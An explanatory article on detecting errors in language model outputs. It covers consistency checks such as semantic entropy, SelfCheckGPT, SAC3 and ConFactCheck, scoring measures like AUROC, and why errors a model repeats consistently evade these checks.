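# Finding errors in language model outputs that consistency checks miss

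## What kinds of error are there, and how is a method for finding them scored?

Large language models, which power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their answers read equally smoothly whether they are right or wrong, so researchers have looked for ways to find the wrong ones without a person checking every line. One of the simplest is a consistency check, which means repeating or rewording the question to see whether the answer changes. This is good at finding guesses, but it misses errors that the model repeats every time. It also gives little help with a claim such as "coffee prevents strokes", where the error may be in how the conclusion was drawn from the evidence.

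Other methods compare the answer with documents, ask a second model about it, examine the first model's internal activity, redo a calculation or have an expert review the text. Each method finds some kinds of error better than others, and a published success rate depends heavily on what counted as an error in the test.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose that after the words "coffee drinkers had" a model gives "15%" a probability of 0.5, "5%" a probability of 0.3 and "20%" a probability of 0.2 (treating each figure as one token). If ten people ask the same question, about five should get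 15%, three 5% and two 20%. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, report a real case in which a model given identical instructions to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, as Anthropic explains in its documentation. Low temperatures favour the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

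In practice, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied, a change in traffic can therefore change which one the model picks. *GYROval* (2026) reports that in the lab's demonstration, 1,000 runs of a large model at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. After the lab removed the effect of batch size, all 1,000 were identical.

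How much outputs vary between runs depends on the model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested two small, older models. At temperature 0, it reports distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. Small changes to the input raised these shares to 57% and 27%, and at temperature 0.7 almost every run produced a new text. These are counts of distinct texts, though, and two texts with completely different wording can still give the same answer.

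Users of recent models may be unable to set the temperature, but they can still ask the same question again. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not offer the setting, and according to Anthropic's *migration guide*, the restrictions on sampling settings in Claude Opus 5 also apply to Claude Fable 5.

Some answers hardly vary. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that models whose token probabilities are close to 0 or 1 are less sensitive to these disturbances, and that short answers are less affected because they contain fewer tokens. But a probability near 1 comes from training and doesn't guarantee that the answer is true. If a model gives a wrong figure a probability of 0.99, about 99 answers in 100 will contain it.

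### A passage with four errors

The following example is invented. Someone asks a model about coffee and health, and it writes:

> Coffee prevents strokes. A 2019 study followed 12,000 nurses, and coffee drinkers had 15% fewer strokes. Marsh and Oduya (2021) confirmed this. Everyone over 60 should drink it.

Suppose the 2019 study exists but found a difference of 5%. Its researchers observed the nurses without assigning anyone to drink coffee, and all the nurses were between 30 and 55. The 2021 paper does not exist.

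The figure and the paper are fabricated facts, which are specific, checkable statements with no basis. A reader with a library catalogue and a copy of the 2019 study could show in a few minutes that both are made up.

The first and last sentences instead contain higher-level errors, which are mistakes about how facts bear on each other. Nurses who drink coffee may also smoke less or exercise more than those who do not, so an observed difference does not show that coffee *prevents* anything. And a study of people up to 55 cannot by itself support advice to everyone over 60. Both errors would remain even if the figure were corrected to 5% and Marsh and Oduya were deleted.

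Specialists notice errors of this sort in real outputs. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, worked with scientists on 68 questions and answers about research papers and sorted the errors they found into 20 patterns in seven categories, including fabricated citations and invented technical terms. The paper also describes errors that a domain expert can catch but a lay reader would probably miss, such as a misrepresented causal relation in an experiment, or two theories conflated because they look alike. In one answer about the testing of a microphone array, the expert noticed that the tests were in the wrong order. The model developer who reviewed the same answer noted missing detail but did not notice the error in the order.

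Two other kinds of error do not appear in the coffee passage. In one, a model can repeat a falsehood from its training text, such as a popular misconception. Researchers loosely call this a false belief, without implying that the model has a mind. If thousands of web pages contain the claim that coffee prevents strokes, the model may repeat it without inventing anything.

A model can also depart from a document the user supplied. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a made-up news article in which a company reports revenue of $2.1 billion, below the expected $2.3 billion. The summary gives the revenue correctly but says the company beat expectations. This is an error because it contradicts the article, regardless of what is true in the real world.

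The boundaries between these kinds of error are loose. The 15% figure is a fabricated fact if the model produced it from memory, but it would be a departure from a document if the user had pasted the 2019 study into the question. The claim "coffee prevents strokes" can be both a false belief learned in training and an unsupported causal inference.

### Whether an error repeats

An error of any of these kinds may or may not recur. An unstable error is a wrong answer that changes when someone repeats or rewords the question. A stable error, which some papers call a "self-consistent error", is a wrong answer that keeps the same meaning across samples and wordings.

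Each kind of error can be stable or unstable across repeated answers. A model asked ten times for the paper that confirmed the nurses study may name Marsh and Oduya once and nine other pairs of authors after that, in which case the fabrication is unstable. If it names Marsh and Oduya all ten times, the fabrication is stable, but the paper still does not exist. The model may misread a supplied table in three answers out of ten or in all of them. It may alternate between "prevents" and "is linked to" in the causal claim, which would expose the error, or it may write "prevents" every time. Even a misconception can be unstable when the training text contained both the myth and its correction.

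Farquhar and colleagues expect a model's wrong answers to vary arbitrarily when it lacks the knowledge, and to be consistent when it learned from erroneous data or reasons badly in a systematic way. The kind of error helps us guess whether the model will repeat it, but confirming this requires asking the question again.

### Two words with conflicting meanings

Most research on these errors uses the term "hallucination", whose meaning has changed over time. According to Liu and colleagues, it first meant machine translations unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything the source did not support, even if it was true. The 2022 *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* still treated as standard the definition of text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Many later papers use it to mean a fluent statement that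 is false.

This difference can change whether an output counts as an error. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and then asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is correct about the world but an error according to the document. They propose that every test should name the "reference world" that determines what is true, and the rule for resolving conflicts between sources. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that world. This clarifies the Holmes case but helps less with the coffee passage, because "coffee prevents strokes" is unknown when judged against the 2019 study alone, and an unknown claim does not count as a hallucination.

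In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) measured the disagreement over definitions in 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these papers, 40% defined hallucination as any factual error, 35% as a confident or plausible error, 21% as output unfaithful to a document or context, and 4% as output that contradicts itself. The team also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, so that "I'm not sure, maybe 15%" would not count as a hallucination, but only four said that their own work had done so. The survey is small, and Kim and colleagues themselves argue for the confident-error definition, but the definitions in the 91 papers vary enough that two "hallucination rates" may measure very different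 things. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 audit of 103 papers, with a survey of 171 practitioners, that also found the definition shifting.

"Confabulation", which some writers prefer, is worse, because two of its technical meanings are nearly opposite. Farquhar and colleagues use it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts off the random choices). Kim and colleagues use it for a confident error that no equivalent rewording, instruction or sampling setting corrects. They call an error that some variant does correct a "semantic illusion", after the mistake people make when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. The US standards institute NIST uses "confabulation" more broadly. In its *Artificial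 Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the term covers all confidently stated false content, including departures from the input and self-contradiction. A footnote there records the objection that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human traits to software.

The table shows how the definitions sort confident wrong answers to a question that someone asks many times in several wordings.

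| Pattern of answers | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Confabulation |
| A different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer each time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |

A detection rate for "confabulations" therefore means little without knowing which definition the testers used. None of the definitions exactly matches "stable error", since Kim and colleagues' confabulations include the middle row, where the answers keep changing.

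### Deciding what is right, and scoring the detector

To test a detector, researchers first need to know which answers are wrong. They usually compare each answer with a reference answer fixed in advance. If 7 of 10 answers match, accuracy is 70%. Deciding what counts as a match takes judgement, however. One of Farquhar and colleagues' questions asks when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, and the model sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes gave only the year. Suppose the reference answer contains the full date, and one of the three answers marked wrong was "1998". A more lenient marker would accept it and report 80%.

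Comparing answers by meaning relies on entailment. One statement entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. "The study followed 12,000 nurses" entails "the study followed more than 10,000 people", but the second does not entail the first. Two statements mean the same if each entails the other. This can depend on context, since "Paris" is equivalent to "the capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to a question about France's capital. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings, tests for entailment in both directions. Checks against documents test only whether the source entails the claim.

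Researchers commonly use a language model to judge entailment, and it also makes mistakes. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a post by OATML, the Oxford group behind the method, mentions a system that treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, although the question depended on the difference between them.

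Once answers have been labeled right or wrong, a detector that flags suspicious ones can be scored on precision and recall. For example, if 20 of 100 answers are wrong, a detector might flag 25 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is 15/25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of wrong answers that it flags, is 15/20, or 75%.

Precision depends on how common errors are, as well as on the detector. This detector flagged 10 of the 80 correct answers, or one in eight. If it checked 100 answers from a better model, with only 4 wrong, then at the same rates it would catch 3 of the errors and raise 12 false alarms. Its precision would fall to 3/15, or 20%.

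Overall recall can be high even when a detector misses most errors of one kind. Suppose that 14 of the original 20 errors were unstable and 6 were stable, and that the detector caught all 14 unstable errors but only one stable error. Its overall recall would still be 75%, but its recall for stable errors would be 17%.

Many detectors give each answer a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, so both figures depend on the threshold the user sets. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer scores higher in five of them,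 all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC can also overstate how well a consistency check works. If a check ranks the 14 unstable errors from the earlier set of 20 above every right answer, it still gives the 6 stable errors the same score as the right answers, because neither ever changes. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, even though the check cannot tell any stable error from a right answer.

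## How do consistency checks work, and what do they catch?

A consistency check uses several answers from a language model to calculate one score for how suspect they are. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues tested in 2024, compares the answers' meanings. Other checks compare whole passages, reword the question or ask again about single facts.

### Semantic entropy step by step

The first step is to ask the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and one at temperature 0.1, which they treated as the model's best attempt. The check is meant to predict whether this best attempt is wrong.

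Next, a program sorts the ten answers into groups by meaning. It uses a language model to judge whether each answer and the first member of each existing group entail each other. If they do, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.

The last step measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

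where the sum runs over all groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times how much rarer strokes were among the coffee drinkers in the nurses study. Six answers mean 15%, three mean 5% and one means 20%. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

If all ten answers mean 15%, there is one group with p = 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. Ten different answers would give ln 10, or about 2.30, which is the maximum for ten samples.

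Plain entropy, the older measure, works on exact wordings, so a model that knows the answer but varies its phrasing looks unsure.

A high score is a warning about the question, but it does not show which answer is right. In the example, the true figure is 5%, which only three of the ten answers gave. The score would still be 0.90 if the true figure were the one given six times.

The calculation above only counts answers, and Farquhar and colleagues call it the discrete version. Their main version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to its tokens, adjusted for length. The two versions performed about equally well, so the check also works with commercial models for which these probabilities are unavailable.

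### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school maths problems, for a total of 30 combinations of task and model. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Some questions came with background passages, but the researchers withheld these because the models made too few errors with them.

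Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for plain entropy. Two other detectors did about as well as plain entropy. In one, the model was shown its own sampled answers and asked whether the main answer was true (0.698). The other was a classifier trained on the model's internal activations (0.687). Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

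The test counted stable errors too, so the average AUROC of 0.790 understates how well the method finds unstable ones. It also limits how many errors could have been stable. Stable errors can at best tie with right answers, so the AUROC cannot exceed u + (1 − u)/2, where u is the share of wrong answers for which the program found more than one meaning among the ten samples. For an average of 0.790, u must average at least 0.58, so on average at most 42% of the errors were stable.

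### When the grouping goes wrong

Some of that variation may come from how the program groups answers. For the question about the British broadcaster, it put two sampled answers that gave the full date in one group and a third that gave only the year in another, because the year does not entail the date. The entropy was about 0.64 instead of 0, so the check flagged a correct answer.

Grouping answers that differ in meaning hides errors. Farquhar and colleagues recommend looking at real examples before relying on the method, partly because their system grouped "brain" with "central nervous system" where the difference mattered. If five answers were "brain" and five were "central nervous system", merging them would lower the entropy from 0.69 to 0.

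Long solutions are harder to group. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) points out that two solutions to a maths problem can share most of their steps and reach different results, or look quite different and reach the same number.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, tried to make the grouping more reliable. Their program first joins identical answers, then answers that a language model represents in nearly the same way. It tests the rest for entailment and contradiction, then reconsiders borderline cases. The new grouping made a large difference when the question came with a passage containing the answer, raising the score of ordinary semantic entropy from 0.61 to 0.73 on one model and from 0.53 to 0.71 on another.

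### Checking the claims in a longer text

A model can write different paragraphs in response to the same prompt even when it has every fact right. For example, one version of a biography may describe the person's family where another describes their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split a text into individual claims and ask about each one separately.

To check the claim "coffee drinkers had 15% fewer strokes", a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer, such as "How did the rate of strokes differ?" The original model then gives three new answers to each question. If the new answers to one question are 5%, 20% and 15%, the program adds the original 15% and groups matching answers. This gives groups of two, one and one, with an entropy of 1.04. The claim's score is the average entropy over the six questions.

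This version uses a looser rule that groups two answers if one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. "1998" and "1 October 1998" now count as the same answer. But this can hide a real disagreement, since "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998".

To test the method, the team had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The researchers judged 45 of the 150 claims in these biographies to be wrong. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true. It also beat a variant that shows the model its own alternative answers, although the variant did slightly better once users discarded more than a fifth of the claims. The test was small and used only biographies from one model.

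Most failures came from the questions, which sometimes didn't test what the claim said. The instructions call for answers as short as "a name, place, or thing" and discourage yes-or-no questions. This works for claims about figures and authors, but not for causal claims such as "coffee prevents strokes". A question such as "What does coffee prevent?" assumes that coffee prevents something. The model could answer "strokes" every time, and the check would not have tested whether coffee prevents them.

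### Comparing whole passages

An earlier method, *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), needs no questions. A model wrote a passage, then 20 more from the same prompt, and each sentence of the first was checked against all 20. A sentence that the other passages support is probably true, and one that they contradict is suspect.

They tried five ways of making the comparison:

- measuring how similar the sentence is to the closest sentence in each sample;
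- writing multiple-choice questions about the passage and answering them from the samples;
- looking for words that rarely appear in the samples;
- using a small entailment model to estimate whether each sample contradicts the sentence;
- asking a language model whether each sample supports the sentence.

The last method worked best. It averages the answers, counting each "no" as 1 and each "yes" as 0, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 passages don't support scores 0.75.

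The test used 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote in the style of Wikipedia. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Manakul and colleagues scored their detectors by AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing scores 73.0 out of 100 on this test, matching the share of sentences with errors. The best version of SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 and the entailment model scored 92.5. Looking for rare words, which takes almost no extra computation once the samples exist, still scored 85.6.

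Many of these passages were wrong from start to finish, which makes errors easier to find. The team also looked for seriously wrong sentences in passages that were not entirely made up, where the best version scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for guessing.

Comparing passages can expose an invented sentence even when nobody would think of the right question to ask. But the best version of this method also penalises true details that the model seldom mentions. If the first passage gives the nurses' ages correctly and only 2 of the other 20 passages mention ages, the sentence scores 0.9. Asking directly about the ages would avoid this false alarm.

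Results also depend on the subject. Muhammed and colleagues applied the same kind of check to solutions that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote for 998 problems from a US mathematics competition. Of these solutions, 14% were fully correct. For finding flawed solutions, where guessing would score 86, the best SelfCheckGPT version scored 95.7, compared with 93.4 on biographies. The rare-word check scored 85.7, no better than guessing. For recognising correct solutions, where guessing would score 14, the best version scored 57.0 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, but a nearly identical check scored only 24.3 with GPT-4o as the judge.

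### Rewording the question

Resampling repeats the exact wording of the question, so it can miss errors that the wording causes. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Is 3691 a prime number?" The number is prime, but GPT-3.5 answered no every time, usually adding that 7 and 13 divide it. Resampling would have missed this error because the answers agreed. When the researchers asked "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?", the model correctly answered yes.

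One method asks a model to reword a question ten ways, removes any rewordings that change the meaning, and collects an answer to each of the rest. The suspicion score is the share of these answers that disagree with the original one. The program has to compare the questions along with the answers, since "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "yes" to "Does 3691 have factors other than 1 and itself?"

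Rewording raised the AUROC from 0.659 to 0.994 on prime numbers. This test was unusually easy because every number in it was prime and the researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves, so the model only had to recognise primes when it saw the rewordings. On two sets of open questions, where GPT-3.5 produced its own wrong answers, the AUROC rose by about 0.07, from 0.742 to 0.813 on one set and from 0.705 to 0.772 on the other.

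Tong and colleagues found less benefit. They measured rewording and their improved grouping separately, on questions without background passages. The table gives the AUROC for two question sets and two models.

| Questions and model | Semantic entropy | With rewording | With better grouping | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Llama3-8B | 0.766 | 0.751 | 0.800 | 0.806 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 0.669 | 0.633 | 0.701 | 0.754 |
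| Trivia, Llama3-8B | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Trivia, Qwen3-14B | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.887 |

Rewording the questions, by itself, made the score slightly worse on general knowledge and slightly better on trivia. On Qwen3-14B, rewording helped much more when combined with better grouping. This may be because reworded questions produce answers with more varied phrasing, which a weak grouping method wrongly counts as disagreement.

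A rewording can also change a question's meaning unnoticed. "Does coffee prevent strokes?" and "Do coffee drinkers have fewer strokes?" look alike, but the first is about cause and the second about correlation, so a careful model should answer them differently. *SAC3* uses a language model to filter rewordings, and that model could miss the difference.

### Asking again about key facts

*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConFactCheck, a check that uses less compute. It picks out the names, dates and numbers in an answer and writes one question for each. A model answers each question once, at low temperature, and a second model compares the result with the original text. In the paper's example, a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked directly for the years, it gives 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the check flags the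 years but not the rest of the sentence.

If the facts match, ConFactCheck also checks the probabilities of the five most likely tokens in the new answer. If these are nearly equal, the model was close to generating something else, so ConFactCheck still flags the fact. This second step raised the AUC-PR by 0.01 to 0.10. It requires token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

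This kind of check can find details that a model writes in passing but does not repeat when asked about them directly. Resampling the whole answer might miss such a detail if the same sentence leads the model to the same figure each time.

Gupta and colleagues compared ConFactCheck with the best version of SelfCheckGPT on four datasets and two models. ConFactCheck scored higher in three of the eight comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. It scored clearly lower on long biographies, with 0.86 against 0.92 for one model and 0.85 against 0.90 for the other. Surprisingly, asking about randomly chosen words worked almost as well as asking about names and numbers.

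One of ConFactCheck's recorded failures is a problem with the scoring. A model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but wrongly dated it to 1952. It was built between 1871 and 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the date, but the test counted the flag as a false alarm because the reference answer contained only the building's name. Vague questions cause genuine failures, such as when ConFactCheck asks "Who was the building named after?" without identifying the building.

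### What the checks cost

The table shows how much extra work the checks needed in the settings that the researchers tested.

| Check | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, one question | 10 answers and up to 90 entailment judgements |
| Semantic entropy, one claim in a long text | 2 requests for questions and 18 answers, plus grouping |
| SelfCheckGPT, passage of eight sentences | 20 passages and 160 yes-or-no judgements |
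| *SAC3*, one question | 10 answers, plus writing, filtering and comparing the rewordings |
| ConFactCheck, one short answer | 3.8 calls on average |

The program makes 90 judgements only in the worst case, when all ten answers differ and it compares every pair in both directions. The long-text version needs around 130 new answers to check a one-paragraph biography containing about seven claims. ConFactCheck saves less time than expected from its number of calls. With one model, it took 9.5 seconds per question, compared with 13.4 for SelfCheckGPT.

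Consistency checks often need only a few samples. Farquhar and colleagues consider about five answers plenty for semantic entropy, and estimate that the whole process takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. Manakul and colleagues found that cutting the samples from 20 to 4 lowered the correlation between their scores and human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. In *SAC3*, the gains shrank after about five rewordings of the question.

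A small sample can miss answers that a model rarely gives. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, the chance that five samples all contain it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance falls to 35% with ten samples and 12% with twenty.

### Results on newer models

Scores from 2026 vary much more than the 2024 results. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested semantic entropy with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, and reports an AUROC of 0.884 on trivia questions, 0.737 on biology questions and 0.688 on medical questions. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) used the same model and trivia from the same collection, but found an AUROC of 0.691. That test had 200 questions and a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.86, so chance may explain much of the gap between the two trivia scores.

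The second test also included a simple measure of how many words the sampled answers share. This measure scored 0.836 on the Llama model, above semantic entropy, and 0.873 on a small Qwen model, below semantic entropy's 0.892. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases. When answers are only a few words long, comparing their meanings may work little better than comparing their words.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the widest comparison, reports lower scores. It tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with five samples per question. On question answering, semantic entropy averaged between 0.59 and 0.66 across four models. SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model did better, at 0.63 to 0.74, and so did perplexity, at 0.67 to 0.76. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer, and it needs no extra samples. On summaries, semantic entropy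 was close to chance, at 0.52 to 0.56.

These averages suggest that 0.79 is too optimistic for a mixed set of tasks. They do not show that the method has become worse, because they include multiple-choice questions and questions with a passage attached, which Farquhar and colleagues left out. The four models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger commercial models.

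Combining signals may help. *BEACON* (2026) reports scores of 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and 0.579 for SelfCheckGPT-style checks. The best run of a detector that combines 31 signals, including semantic entropy and stability under rewording, scored 0.825.

Better measures of consistency would still miss errors that a model makes consistently. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) used multiple-choice questions in many wordings and found that common detectors based on a model's uncertainty track whether its answers are consistent rather than whether they are correct.

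## Which errors survive resampling and rewording?

A consistency check cannot distinguish a stable wrong answer from a stable right one. In the coffee example, the true figure is 5%, but ten answers of 15% have an entropy of 0, the same as ten answers of 5% would.

This applies to any score that depends only on how many answers fall into each group, not on which group is right. Rewording the question gives the model more chances to change its answer, but it cannot expose an error that the model repeats under every wording. Sebastian Farquhar, who worked on semantic entropy, acknowledged this limit in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

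A consistency check can do worse than chance when all the errors it has to find are stable. These errors get the same inconsistency score as stable right answers and a lower score than right answers that vary. If a share v of the right answers varies, the AUROC is (1 − v)/2, or 0.40 when v = 0.2.

### Stable errors in larger models

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common stable errors are. They tested nine open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Each model first answered at temperature 0. If that answer was wrong, the model answered 15 more times at temperature 0.5, and they counted the error as stable only if all 15 answers meant the same as the first.

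Larger models made far fewer unstable errors but about as many stable errors, or slightly more, so stable errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. For example, if a small model made 30 unstable and 10 stable errors, and a larger one made 10 of each, the stable share would rise from 25% to 50%.

The number of errors that count as stable depends on the settings. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time has a 46% chance of giving it 15 times in a row, so requiring 15 identical answers excluded many nearly stable errors. But sampling at a temperature of 0.5 makes more errors look stable, because answers vary less than at the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used.

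Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and question set, they compared a test whose errors were all stable with one that had the same number of unstable errors. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Detector | Unstable errors | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
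| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy scored below 0.5 on stable errors in six of the eight cases. Its lowest score was 0.36, which the formula above gives if about 27% of the right answers varied and none of the wrong ones did.

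The argument about spread doesn't apply to the other three detectors. For example, a model could repeat a wrong answer every time and still give its tokens a slightly lower probability than those of a right answer. But all three also did worse on stable errors. The probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, did best, and adding a second model's activations improved it.

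### Changing the prompt

Tan and colleagues repeated each question in the same words. *Rethinking Hallucinations* instead varied the prompt, using multiple-choice tests and 16 models from 2021 to 2024 with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The changes differed between tests:

- For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, the researchers put the answer options in 20 different orders.
- For TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, they shuffled six example questions and answers that came before the real question.
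- For Wiki-FACTOR, a set based on Wikipedia, they had a language model reword the text ten ways.

On Med-HALT, five of the six models in the main results changed their answer at least once on half or more of the questions. Their accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation below one percentage point, because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both scored about 35%, but Llama 2 changed its answer on 61% of the questions and Llama 3 on 31%, so a consistency check would probably catch more of Llama 2's errors.

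On TruthfulQA, the same six models changed their answers on only 17% to 23% of the questions, and most of their errors were stable. This stability fits the purpose of the test, since misconceptions that are common in the training text should recur whatever the prompt. However, shuffling the examples before a question may change fewer answers than shuffling the answer options, so the two tests are not directly comparable.

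The definition of a stable answer was also looser than Tan and colleagues'. It required two randomly chosen versions of the prompt to give the same answer at least 80% of the time, so an answer that appeared in 18 of 20 versions would pass.

The paper's conclusion that detectors find inconsistency rather than error holds best for TruthfulQA. The researchers compared four uncertainty-based detectors' average scores for different groups of answers across the 16 models. On TruthfulQA, all four detectors showed a statistically significant difference between stable and unstable answers, but none did between right and wrong ones. On the other two tests, six of the eight comparisons between right and wrong answers were significant, so the detectors carried some information about correctness there, probably because many of the errors were unstable.

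### Errors that no wording corrects

Kim and colleagues tested whether any version of a question would produce the right answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B short factual questions in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings. They called an error a semantic illusion if at least one version corrected it, and a confabulation if the model was confident and no version corrected it.

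Neither confabulations nor semantic illusions match stable errors exactly. Confabulations include wrong answers that keep changing, which a consistency check would flag easily, while semantic illusions can be almost stable. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly (about five out of 30) and Llama 13% (about four). The remaining paraphrases could all have produced the same wrong answer.

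The team sorted the errors twice, the second time after adding an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. In this second sort, they put an error in a third group if the model expressed doubt in at least one version and never gave the right answer. The table shows the size of each group and the share of its errors that seven uncertainty-based detectors missed on average.

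| Kind of error | Share of errors, no invitation | Missed | Share of errors, with invitation | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 34.2% | 4% | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 35.6% | 64% | 35.9% |
| Expressed doubt | 2% | 22.9% | 32% | 30.8% |

Without the invitation to express doubt, the detectors missed confabulations about as often as semantic illusions. With it, they missed half of the confabulations. The detectors received only the original question in both cases, so the invitation did not make them worse. It narrowed the confabulations to errors that the model asserted even when it was allowed to express doubt, and these were harder to detect.

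Out of 100 errors, the detectors missed about 12 confabulations under the first sorting and about two under the second. Individual detectors varied widely around the averages, with standard deviations of 25 to 34 percentage points for the two kinds of error.

The result suggests that consistency checks might catch more errors if some versions of the question let the model decline to answer, which would be easy to add. For most errors that no rewording corrected, the model expressed doubt at least once. But this would only be useful for detecting errors if the model rarely expressed doubt about correct answers, and sorting the errors does not measure that.

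Kim and colleagues also compared detectors by the kind of signal they use:

- Verbal signals, meaning doubt that the model expresses in words, worked best for the third group and worst for confabulations, which contain no such words.
- Semantic signals, which measure agreement between samples, were the most useful for correcting semantic illusions.
- Internal signals, taken from the model's activations, were the best of the three at detecting confabulations, and detected them more often than semantic illusions.

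These comparisons rest on two verbal, three semantic and four internal methods, with two methods counted in two groups each. The results agree with Tan and colleagues' finding that probes do better than semantic entropy on stable errors. A method that detects an error may still fail to correct it. Without the invitation, the uncertainty-based methods that try to correct answers fixed 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations.

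### Why some errors are stable

Tan and colleagues suggest that stable errors may come from common misconceptions in the training text or from biases that later training introduces, but they did not test either explanation.

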